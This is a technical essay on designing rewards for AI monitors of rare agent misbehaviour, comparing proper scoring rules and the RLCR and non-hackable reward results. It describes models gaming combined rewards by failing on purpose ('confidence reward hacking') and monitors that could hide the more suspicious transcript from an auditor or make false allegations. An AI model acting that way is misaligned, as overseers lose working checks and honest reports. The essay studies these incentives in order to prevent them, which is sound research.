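### What looking is worth when misbehavior is rare

Before looking at a case, the monitor's belief is the base rate b. After looking, its belief p is higher on some cases and lower on others, but still averages b. The expected gain from looking is the average of G(p) minus G(b), where G(p) is the expected reward of an honest monitor with belief p. For the Brier score, this gain is the average of (p−b)², which is the discrimination term from the earlier split of the average score.

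If looking at a case always settles it, the monitor can honestly state 0 or 1 and get the maximum score of 0. At a base rate of 2%, always stating 0.02 gets an average of −0.0196 under the Brier score and −0.098 under the logarithmic score, so looking can raise the average by at most 0.0196 or 0.098. At a base rate of 50%, it could raise the average by up to 0.25 or 0.69.

Nearly all of the gain from looking at the cases comes from the few that are misbehavior. Stating 0 instead of 0.02 on an innocent case raises the Brier reward by only 0.0004, while stating 1 instead of 0.02 on a case of misbehavior raises it by 0.96. A batch of 50 cases has a 36% chance of containing no misbehavior, and looking at every case in such a batch raises the total reward by 0.02.

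Suppose the developer deducts 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the monitor writes, and a careful look takes 3,000 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.03. Under the Brier score with λ = 1, the monitor then does best to state 0.02 on every case, even though a careful look would always give it the right answer. A deduction for using tools has the same effect, and so does any credit the monitor could earn by using a limited answer length for something else. Khosravi and colleagues deduct up to 0.1 from their prescription guardrails for an answer that is too long. If a careful look incurred that whole penalty, the penalty would exceed the gain from looking under either score at a base rate of 2%.

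Most looks don't settle the case. Suppose looking turns up something suspicious in a fifth of cases, raising the monitor's belief to 0.1, and lowers the belief to 0 in the rest. This would be very useful to the operator, who could ignore 80% of the traffic, but the gain is only 0.0016 under the Brier score and 0.033 under the logarithmic score. For this look to be worth 0.03 under the Brier score, the developer would have to raise λ to about 19.

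A monitor that glances at each case first can save the careful look for the more suspicious ones. If it assigns a probability of p after the glance, it can gain at most p(1−p) under the Brier score by looking further, which exceeds 0.03 only if p is between about 0.031 and 0.969. A monitor that assigns 0.025 after a glance would therefore stop there, although the operator whose alarm is set at 0.02 would want to know more.

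The developer could also train on an even mix of misbehavior and innocent cases. This raises the maximum Brier gain to 0.25, but someone must then adjust the monitor's probabilities for the lower base rate in real traffic.

### Scoring rules that reward effort

Gneiting and Raftery write that proper scoring rules encourage a forecaster to be careful as well as honest. The examples above show that the incentive to be careful can be very weak. Nane and Cooke (2024) similarly distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Several economists and computer scientists have asked which proper rule gives a forecaster the most reason to assess each case carefully.

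*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster who either makes an effort or doesn't. The study was prompted by the failure of standard scoring rules in peer grading, where teachers want students to take reviewing one another's work seriously. It looks for the proper rule that maximizes the expected gain from effort when every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a designer could increase the gain indefinitely by multiplying every score by a larger number.

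The best rule makes G(p) a V-shaped function with its corner at the base rate. For a monitor facing a 2% base rate, one version of it works as follows:

- On misbehavior, the monitor earns 1 if it states more than 0.02 and 0 otherwise.
- On an innocent case, it earns 0 if it states more than 0.02 and 1/49 otherwise.

The V-shaped rule is the matched detection bonus from earlier, with the alarm threshold at the base rate, plus a fixed reward on innocent cases. It strongly rewards looking at the case because its corner is at the uninformed monitor's belief. If looking moves the belief by a small distance d, the expected score rises in proportion to d under the V-shaped rule, but only by d² under the Brier score. The table compares the expected gains at a base rate of 2%. One row uses the logarithmic score, with q clipped at 1/203 (the limit Tan and colleagues suggest) and the score rescaled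 so that its range is also 1.

| Reward | Gain if looking settles every case | Gain if looking raises a fifth of cases to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0196 | 0.0016 |
| Logarithmic | 0.098 | 0.033 |
| Logarithmic, clipped, range of 1 | 0.0175 | 0.0055 |
| V-shaped at 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0.0163 |

For a look that settles every case, the logarithmic score's advantage over the Brier score comes entirely from its larger range. For the weaker look, the logarithmic score still gains over three times as much as the Brier score after rescaling, and the V-shaped rule gains ten times as much. But the theorem of Li and colleagues implies that when the base rate b is below one half, no proper rule with a range of 1 can make looking worth more than b. At a base rate of 2%, a developer who deducts 0.03 for looking has to reduce the deduction or increase the score's range to make looking worthwhile.

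The V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports above 0.02 earn the same reward. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this. Equivalently, a developer can add the matched bonus to a Brier score. With the earlier values of B = 0.5 and t = 0.02, the gain from the weaker look rises from 0.0016 to 0.0098.

The designer also has to know the base rate. If the true rate is 5% and looking moves beliefs only between 0.03 and 0.07, a V-shaped rule built for 2% gives the monitor no reason to look, because the same side of the threshold is always best. Li and colleagues show that a designer can estimate the rate from a sample of cases with little loss. For a designer who knows nothing about the rate, they prove that the Brier score's worst-case gain is within a factor of 32 of the best that any single rule can guarantee. They also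 cite Chen and Yu (2021), who found that the Brier score is the best worst-case choice for a large family of problems.

Monitors often judge several kinds of misbehavior at once. Li and colleagues show that averaging a separate score for each question can leave almost no reward for effort. Suppose a monitor faces ten independent questions, each with a base rate of one half, and looking has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the answer to each. If the developer averages ten V-shaped scores, looking gains 0.05. If the developer scores only the question where the monitor's report has the highest expected reward, looking gains 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it reveals at least one answer. The other reports then go unscored, so a developer who needs all ten probabilities would also have to keep some separate scoring.

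Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, consider a forecaster who can keep looking for as long as it is worthwhile. A coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The forecaster can flip the coin as many times as she likes at a cost of c per flip, and then states the probability that tomorrow's flip will be heads. One more flip after n flips raises her expected reward by about p(1−p)w(p)/(2n²), where w is the rule's weight function. She stops when this falls below c, so the number of flips is approximately

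n = √(p(1−p)w(p)/(2c)).

With the Brier score, w(p) = 2 and the number of flips is proportional to √(p(1−p)), so the forecaster flips a coin with p = 0.02 only 28% as many times as a fair one. With the logarithmic score, w(p) = 1/(p(1−p)) and the number of flips is the same for every coin. Neyman and colleagues scale the rules so that a perfectly informed forecaster's average score exceeds an uninformed forecaster's by the same amount under each rule. With that scaling, the logarithmic score leads to about 3.3 times as many flips as the Brier score at p = 0.02, and 7% fewer at p = 0.5.

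They also derive the rule that minimizes the average error. Its weight function rises even more steeply near 0 and 1 than the logarithmic score's. According to their formula, the average error is about 3% above the minimum with the logarithmic score and 11% above it with the Brier score. These differences are small because most coins in the model have probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1, but at p = 0.02 the Brier error is 1.8 times the logarithmic one. If the goal is to minimize the largest errors instead of the average, the best weight function w is proportional to p(1−p), which would give a monitor of rare misbehavior even less reason to look than the Brier score does.

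Increasing λ reduces the error only slowly in this model. The error is proportional to the fourth root of c, and multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect as dividing c by λ. Halving the error therefore takes a reward 16 times as large.

The two theories suggest different changes to a monitor's reward. If the monitor mainly decides whether to open a case at all, weight at the base rate helps most. If it mainly decides how long to keep reading, the V-shaped rule lets it stop as soon as it knows which side of 0.02 its belief is on, while a score that is steep near zero gives it more reason to continue. Neither theory fits a monitor closely. The results of Neyman and colleagues hold as the cost per flip approaches zero, and reading a transcript isn't much like flipping a coin, because 50 ordinary steps may reveal almost nothing before one line settles the case.

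### Rewarding calibration over a batch

A developer who wants trustworthy probabilities might reward calibration directly, by computing the expected calibration error over a batch of cases and giving the monitor a higher reward for a lower error. A monitor that always states the base rate, 0.02, earns the maximum reward in the long run because its calibration error is zero, as it was for Monitor A, which stated 0.1 on every case. Examining the cases can't lower the error any further, so even a slight penalty for doing so makes the constant report the better choice.

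*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies monitors that estimate the probability that the assumptions behind a safety proof hold while a machine is running. It warns that a monitor judged only on calibration could "cheat" by always stating the average probability, giving up its ability to discriminate. The paper therefore also reports the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve, a measure of discrimination that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

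On a simulated underwater vehicle, they compared several ways of combining two monitors into one prediction of safety. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error, 0.079 against 0.14 for a Bayesian method. But the Bayesian method was better at separating safe from unsafe moments (0.917 against 0.829) and had a lower average Brier penalty (0.153 against 0.173). A reward for calibration alone would have favored logistic regression despite its worse results on the other two measures.

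In a finite batch, a calibration reward can favor the less informative monitor. Monitor B, which stated 0.4 on a suspicious fifth of cases and 0.025 on the rest, is as well calibrated in the long run as A, which stated the base rate on every case. But in random batches of 1,000 cases, chance alone gives A an average calibration error of about 0.0076 and B about 0.0090, because the observed rates in B's smaller groups are noisier.

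The same measure does little harm as a small addition to a proper score. B's average Brier reward is 0.0225 higher than A's, so with λ = 1 the calibration term would need a weight of about 15 before A's total reward exceeded B's.

### Skill scores and hedging in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long compared forecasts with the base rate, which they call climatology. The U.S. Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965. Two years later, Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein published a note on "hedging," the term Brier had used in 1950. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) cites the note for the definition of hedging as stating a probability that differs from the one the forecaster believes.

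The skill scores mentioned earlier usually take the base-rate forecast as their reference:

1 − (forecaster's Brier penalty)/(base-rate forecast's Brier penalty),

so the base-rate forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. It looks like a natural way to stop a monitor from earning credit for stating 0.02. But in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy showed that two common versions were improper. The version defined on individual forecasts could encourage a considerable amount of hedging, while the version defined on collections of forecasts generally encouraged only a modest amount.

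Computing a skill score separately for each case distorts the monitor's reports, because it divides each penalty by the constant forecast's penalty on that case. At a base rate of 2%, the constant forecast's penalty is 0.0004 on an innocent case and 0.9604 on misbehavior, so an error on an innocent case counts 2,401 times as much as an equal error on misbehavior. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem of weighting cases by their outcome. A monitor with a belief of 0.9 does best to report 0.004, and an alarm set at 0.02 doesn't sound until the belief reaches 0.98.

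Computing one skill score for the whole batch is much safer, but the divisor still varies with the outcomes if the developer takes the base rate from that batch. Suppose a batch has 50 cases and one of the other 49 is misbehavior. If the remaining case is innocent, the base rate is 0.02 and the divisor is 0.0196. If it is misbehavior, the base rate is 0.04 and the divisor is 0.0384. An error on this case therefore counts about half as much if the case is misbehavior, so the monitor gains by understating the probability of misbehavior. In larger batches, a single case changes the divisor less.

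| Cases in batch | Misbehavior among the others | Best report for belief 0.02 | Best report for belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.019 | 0.49 |

Murphy found that the collective score is approximately strictly proper for batches of 100 or more forecasts. The table suggests that a monitor of rare misbehavior needs larger batches, because the distortion depends mostly on the number of misbehavior cases in the batch.

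Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from data outside the batch, because the divisor is then a constant. Subtracting the base-rate forecast's score instead of dividing by it also keeps it proper, just as subtracting rivals' scores did. However, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues that skill scores are often misleading and that the original scores contain more useful information.

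Some meteorologists wanted a score to be "equitable," meaning that all constant forecasts get the same expected score, since they all show the same lack of skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages separate scores for each case can be equitable. For smooth rules, the weight function gives a short version of the argument. If the base rate is b and a monitor always reports q, the slope of its expected reward with respect to q is (b−q)w(q). This is zero at every q only if w is zero everywhere, in which case every report earns the same expected reward.

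Under any strictly proper rule, then, the base rate is the best constant report, so a developer who wants all constant reports to score equally has to give up strict propriety. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important, and suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best score that an unskilled forecast could get. For a monitor at a 2% base rate, that means comparing its average Brier reward with the −0.0196 it would get for always stating the base rate, rather than the −0.25 for always stating 0.5.

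## The case for a combined reward that stays honest

Most of the distortions described so far come from adding a term without checking how its value changes with the stated probability. A developer who checks this can combine everything in one reward and still get honest reports. Supporters can cite a theorem and training runs in which models became much better calibrated while losing almost no accuracy.

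The evidence comes from language models that answer questions and state their confidence. Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, p is the probability that the answer is right given the information available to the model, and q is the stated confidence. Unlike a monitor that judges a fixed case, such a model can change p by choosing a different answer.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

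*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

y − (q−y)²,

which is 1 for a right answer plus a Brier score with weight λ = 1. It isn't obvious that this is safe. The Brier score is highest when the model is certain, and a model can easily be certain that an answer is wrong. If someone asks it for the capital of Australia, it can answer "banana" with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score.

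The theorem in the paper states that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. The proof takes two steps. For any given answer, the reward for being right doesn't depend on q, so the Brier score alone decides which q is best, and that is q = p. An honest model therefore expects p from the first term and −p(1−p) from the second, for a total of

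p − p(1−p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one with the highest chance of being right. "Banana" earns 0, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both needed paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The main test used questions that included both. The researchers also trained a model on math problems, and they compared each RLCR model with one rewarded only for right answers.

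| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Three math datasets | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Three math datasets | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

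The first four rows come from the models trained on HotpotQA, and the last two from the models trained on math. RLCR also improved discrimination. On HotpotQA, the area under the ROC curve was 0.69 for the RLCR model and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the model rewarded only for right answers.

Part of the improvement came from having the model analyze its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward mattered more. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09 when researchers told it to skip the analysis, while the other model's error was 0.34 even when it wrote the same kind of analysis.

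On HotpotQA, RLCR even did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right. That second model had a calibration error of 0.07. The researchers suggest that a single model can use what it learned in solving the problem to judge its solution. On math, however, the second model separated right from wrong answers better than the plain RLCR model did (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR also helped some models more than others, cutting calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

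### When a wrong answer scores better

The theorem depends on the weight λ. With a different weight on the Brier score, an honest model expects

p − λp(1−p).

At λ = 2, if a model's best answer has a probability p = 0.3 of being right, the expected reward for giving that answer with honest confidence is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ.

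| Weight λ on the Brier score | Failing on purpose scores better when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Raising λ reduces the distortion from most other added terms, but here it gives the model an incentive to stop trying. The developer can avoid this by raising the reward for right answers in proportion to λ, to at least 10 when λ = 10.

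With the logarithmic score at λ = 1, failing on purpose scores better whenever p is below about 0.648. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* covers any proper score. The reward for a right answer must be at least

λ[S(p,0) − S(p,1)]

for every p, where the bracket is how much more the score gives when the answer is wrong. For the Brier score the bracket is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough for every p. A small weight does confine the problem to very unlikely answers. At λ = 0.1, failing on purpose scores better only when p is below about 1 in 8,100.

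The researchers tested this on a toy task. A model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and predicts the next draw. It can also answer −1, which is never right, and state a confidence of 0. With so few draws, even the best guess usually has a probability of being right well below 0.648. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 on nearly every question, and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On calibration alone, the first model looked better because its calibration error and Brier penalty were both 0.00.

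The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA. It reached 59.5% accuracy, and the researchers saw no sign of hacking. But that test used only questions with both paragraphs present, so a model that gave up only when evidence was missing could have done just as well.

### The condition for a non-hackable reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which combined rewards are safe from this hack, including rewards in which the payment for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. As before, a right answer earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). They call a pair of functions *non-hackable* if it has three properties:

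- f rises with q, and g falls.
- For every p, the model expects the most from stating q = p.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with p. They call this "best effort."

They also define a weak version that allows ties, so it includes the plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the second property implies the first.

We have already met the part of their theorem that guarantees honest confidence. The remaining clause is

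f(0) ≥ g(0),

meaning that as the stated confidence approaches 0, a right answer must still earn at least as much as a wrong one. To see why this is enough, differentiate the honest model's expected reward, p·f(p) + (1−p)·g(p). The slope is

f(p) − g(p) + [p·f′(p) + (1−p)·g′(p)].

The bracket is zero whenever honesty is optimal, which leaves f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with p and g falls, this difference is smallest at p = 0. If it is at least zero there, it is at least zero everywhere, so the model never gains by making its answer less likely to be right.

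For the Brier score with weight λ, f(0) = 1 − λ and g(0) = 0, so the clause requires λ ≤ 1. At λ = 2 and zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A developer can check a proposed reward with one line of arithmetic before training.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on several datasets with a variant of GRPO to see whether models exploit hackable rewards. They sorted the test questions by difficulty. The table gives the accuracy on two of the datasets: their own version of HotpotQA-Modified and DeepMath, a set of math problems. Every reward in the table except the last, which we discuss below, gives 1 for a right answer.

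| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| Plus Brier, λ = 1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Plus Brier, λ = 2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plus logarithmic, λ = 1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
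| Plus logarithmic, λ ≈ 0.19 | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.406 | 0.426 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.611 | 0.400 | 0.192 | 0.331 | 0.226 | 0.292 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier weight from 1 to 2 made a harmless reward damaging. Compared with rewarding only right answers, accuracy fell by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because failing on purpose scores better only when the model is likely to be wrong anyway. On DeepMath, where the model had at best an even chance of being right on average, it almost completely stopped trying to answer correctly. By the last step of training, models that hacked the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

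A developer could easily miss the partial version. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on easy questions while abandoning hard ones.

The logarithmic score with a weight of about 0.19 worked because the experiment didn't allow a stated confidence below 1/202. Above that level, a higher chance of being right always raises the expected reward. When the team removed the reward for right answers and trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

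Models trained with a hackable reward didn't always learn to exploit it. On a third dataset, BigMath, the model trained with λ = 2 answered 31.9% of the hard questions correctly, almost the same as the 32.3% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Finding no exploitation on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Second, the theorem identifies rewards to avoid, but a non-hackable reward can still train a model badly. The Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1−q) for a wrong one, satisfies every clause of the theorem. Yet training with it produced an accuracy of 0.331 on DeepMath's easy questions, compared with 0.531 with a reward for right answers only. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little credit for modest progress. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by 0.016 under the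 hybrid, 0.03 under RLCR and 0.1 under the reward for right answers only. The hybrid also penalizes confident mistakes heavily, with a penalty of 4.3 at the highest confidence the experiment allowed, which may hinder a model that starts out overconfident.

### Penalties matched to a confidence threshold

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. Tan and colleagues connect their theorem to a remedy by Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that testing language models only for accuracy encourages them to make things up. Under the remedy, the tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). This is the matched detection bonus with declining in place of staying silent, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining exactly when p, the chance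 of being right, is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3, so a model with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.6 if it answers and does better to decline.

A single threshold teaches the model only to tell whether p is above or below it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests such a reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0.5. When the researchers told the trained model never to decline and to state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR at the same accuracy of 62.1%.

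The tester can get a full probability by combining every threshold, like the earlier mixture of alarms, with a stated q counting as an answer at every threshold up to q. If each threshold t has weight 2(1−t), a right answer earns

∫ 2(1−t) dt, taken from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1−q)²,

and a wrong answer loses

∫ 2t dt, taken from 0 to q, which is q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Tan and colleagues, building on work by Jiayun Wu, Sean Wu and their colleagues, prove that every non-hackable reward, including the weak kind, is a mixture of such threshold tests plus one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones. The amount for right answers must be at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

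The mixture also shows why failing on purpose can't help. A model that doubts its answer can decline any threshold test and get 0 from it. If it gives a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it declines every test and gets 0 in total. An honest attempt does at least as well on average, because it declines only the bad bets.

A developer can choose the weights. In the reward that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-4, the weight function w falls from about 3.7 at a threshold of 0.02 to 1.3 at 0.5, whereas the Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward, but understating p lowers it more than overstating p by the same amount. Models trained on rewards of this type tended to be more confident than those trained on the Brier version, and they stayed about as accurate on all four datasets. If misbehavior is rare and missing it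 does serious harm, an operator might prefer a monitor that tends to be too suspicious when it errs.

### Fixed questions and chosen allegations

Whether a monitor can use this hack depends on what the developer asks it. If the question is "Did the agent tamper with the tests?", the label y stays the same whatever the monitor writes. The monitor can't turn an uncertain case into a certain one, so honest reporting is optimal at any λ, and λ doesn't need a limit of 1.

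Much the same is true of a monitor that chooses between two verdicts, "flag" and "clear," and states its confidence in the one it chose. If the more likely verdict has a probability p of being right, the other has a probability of 1 − p. Their expected rewards are p − λp(1−p) and (1−p) − λp(1−p). The Brier part is the same for both, so the more likely verdict earns 2p − 1 more at every λ. The hack works again if the monitor can also write something that always counts as wrong, such as "unclear," with a confidence of 0. At λ = 10, "unclear" scores better unless p is at least 0.9.

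A monitor that chooses which violation to allege is in the same position as a model answering questions. Suppose it assigns probability 0.3 to the agent having tampered with the tests and 0.1 to the agent having deleted a log. A correct allegation earns 1, and a Brier score with weight λ applies to the stated probability that the allegation is correct.

| Allegation | Probability that it is correct | Expected reward, λ = 1 | Expected reward, λ = 2 |
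|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with the tests | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Deleted a log | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Something the monitor knows is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 2, the monitor makes a false allegation and gives it a probability of 0. That probability is honest, but the operator never learns that there was a 30% chance of tampering.

With λ = 1, the monitor reports the suspected tampering. But the reward is still highest for the allegation most likely to be correct, which may not be the one the operator most needs to hear. The two are the same when a question has one right answer, but a transcript can contain several violations. If the monitor is 90% sure that the agent also ignored a formatting instruction, alleging that earns 0.81. "No violation" causes a similar problem if it counts as an allegation. In the example above, it could have a probability of 0.6 and earn 0.36, and on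 ordinary traffic it would nearly always be the best answer. From a stated confidence of 0.6 in "no violation", the operator can infer a 40% chance that something is wrong, but not what to look for.

The developer can avoid this by asking two questions. The first is fixed and is about the probability that the agent misbehaved at all. The second is which serious violation is most likely, and how likely it is. Only the second question needs the combined reward, and λ should be at most 1 there.

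A λ well below 1 may be better. At λ = 1, RLCR's expected reward is p², which barely differs between violations when all of them are unlikely. Naming a violation with a probability of 0.02 instead of one with 0.01 raises the expected reward by only 0.0003, so a small length penalty could outweigh it. At λ = 0.5, the gain is about 0.005, some 17 times as much. The drawback is that the scoring term is then weaker, so any other added terms can distort the stated probability more.

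### Adding a small score to a larger payment

Operators usually care about some violations more than others. If a correct allegation of sabotage earns 1 and a correct allegation of a petty violation earns 0.1, then alleging sabotage with a probability of 0.3 has an expected value of 0.3, while alleging a petty violation with a probability of 0.9 has an expected value of only 0.09. The reward now depends on which allegation the monitor makes as well as on whether it is correct, so the RLCR theorem no longer applies.

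A result by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, covers payments like this. In their setting, a forecaster states what would happen under each action that a decision-maker could take, and the decision-maker takes the action that looks best. The forecaster receives

U + Δ·S′,

where U is the decision-maker's utility, S′ is a strictly proper score for the forecast about the chosen action, and both lie between 0 and 1. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ, the forecaster does best to let the best action win and to state the true probabilities for it. Steering the decision-maker to another action would lose more than Δ in utility, and the score can return at most Δ.

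The same argument works for a monitor that chooses which allegation to make. In the sabotage example, the two expected values differ by 0.21. With Δ = 0.2 and a Brier score shifted to 1 − (q−y)², the expected reward is 0.458 for alleging sabotage and 0.272 for alleging the petty violation.

The result also helps when a monitor's report decides which cases anyone checks. Suppose an auditor has time for one of two transcripts and opens the one with the higher stated probability of misbehavior. The monitor believes the probability is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. It receives a Brier score only for the transcript the auditor opens. If it reports honestly, the auditor opens the first, and the expected score is −0.25. If it states 0.2 for the first, the auditor opens the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The monitor therefore scores better by hiding the more suspicious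 transcript, because that transcript's outcome is harder to predict. Boeken and colleagues use these numbers in an example about actions, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. They also prove that under broad conditions an ordinary proper score can't guarantee correct forecasts when the forecast influences which action is taken.

Rewarding the monitor for what the audit finds solves the problem. If the monitor receives 1 when the auditor finds misbehavior, plus 0.2 times the shifted Brier score, honest reports have an expected reward of 0.65 and the misleading ones have 0.41.

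This guarantee covers only the transcript that the auditor opens. The monitor could state 0.1 for the second transcript instead of 0.25 without losing any reward, so nobody should use that number to rank the remaining cases. Boeken and colleagues describe another method, from Chen and colleagues (2011), that protects both numbers. The auditor sometimes opens the less suspicious transcript, and the developer divides each score by the probability that the auditor would open that transcript. On average, both transcripts then count equally whatever the monitor reports, though scores from rarely opened transcripts become large and noisy.

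The developer also needs to know the smallest gap between expected utilities, and in practice two allegations can be almost equally valuable. RLCR doesn't need a gap. A model that switches to an answer that is d less likely to be right loses d from the first term and can gain at most λd from the Brier score. With other payments and no guaranteed gap, a monitor that picks its own allegation may choose a slightly worse one. The loss in expected utility is at most Δ/4, or 0.05 when Δ = 0.2, because an honest monitor's expected shifted Brier score is always between 0.75 and 1. The stated probability still stays honest, since the payment for the allegation doesn't depend on q.

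### From answering questions to monitoring

None of the models in these experiments was trained as a monitor. They had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and answered questions with definite right answers, which are often easier to check than whether an agent misbehaved.

The mix of cases differs too. The models were right about 62% of the time on HotpotQA, so there was plenty of reward for both right answers and accurate confidence. A monitor that looks for violations in ordinary traffic might face a base rate of 2%. The calibration error of 0.03 is also less reassuring at that base rate, because the researchers measured it with ten bins. If the bins have equal width, every probability below 0.1 falls into the same bin, and the measure can't show whether a monitor distinguishes 0.005 from 0.05, which an operator needs to know if the alarm sounds at 0.02.

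The theorems also don't help with explanation credit if the developer doesn't know how that credit varies with q. A direct test of the combined approach would train monitors to name violations that occur at a realistic base rate, with λ set to 0.5, 1 and 2. It would then count how often each monitor names the planted violation when the evidence is weak.

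## The case for rewarding the probability separately

Some researchers train the stated probability on its own score and use the other rewards to train other parts of the output, instead of working out how each added term varies with q.

A developer can reward q separately from the explanation because a language model writes its output token by token, and training adjusts the probability of each token. GRPO normally gives every token in an output the same credit, based on the output's total reward, but a developer can instead calculate the credit for each part separately. If the explanation's grade affects only the credit for the explanation's tokens, it doesn't directly train the monitor to change q to get a better grade.

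### Separate credit for reasoning and confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, do this for models that solve problems and state their confidence, so y is again 1 for a right answer. They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model is somewhat more confident in its right answers, making those answers more common also raises its average confidence, which calibration training is trying to lower. For a squared-error measure of calibration, they find that the two training directions have an inner product of

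−2(C − A)·Cov(y,q),

where C is the average confidence, A is the accuracy and Cov(y,q) is the covariance between correctness and confidence. An overconfident model has C above A, so the product is negative and the directions oppose each other.

The proof leaves out a term, however. It treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although training for accuracy raises that target. With the missing term, the inner product is

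2(C − A)·[Var(y) − Cov(y,q)].

The covariance can't exceed the variance of y when q is between 0 and 1, so this is never negative for an overconfident model. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and states a confidence of 0.95 on those and 0.85 on the rest. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 50% without changing those two confidence levels, average confidence rises to 0.90, but the excess falls to 0.40. The argument for separation therefore has to rest on experiments.

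Ma and colleagues call their method DCPO, for Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. It does this eight times for each problem.
2. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
3. The confidence earns −|q−t|. The target t is halfway between y and the share of the eight answers that are right.
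4. The program compares each reward with the group's average for that reward alone.
5. A mask applies the first result only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the second only to the confidence tokens.

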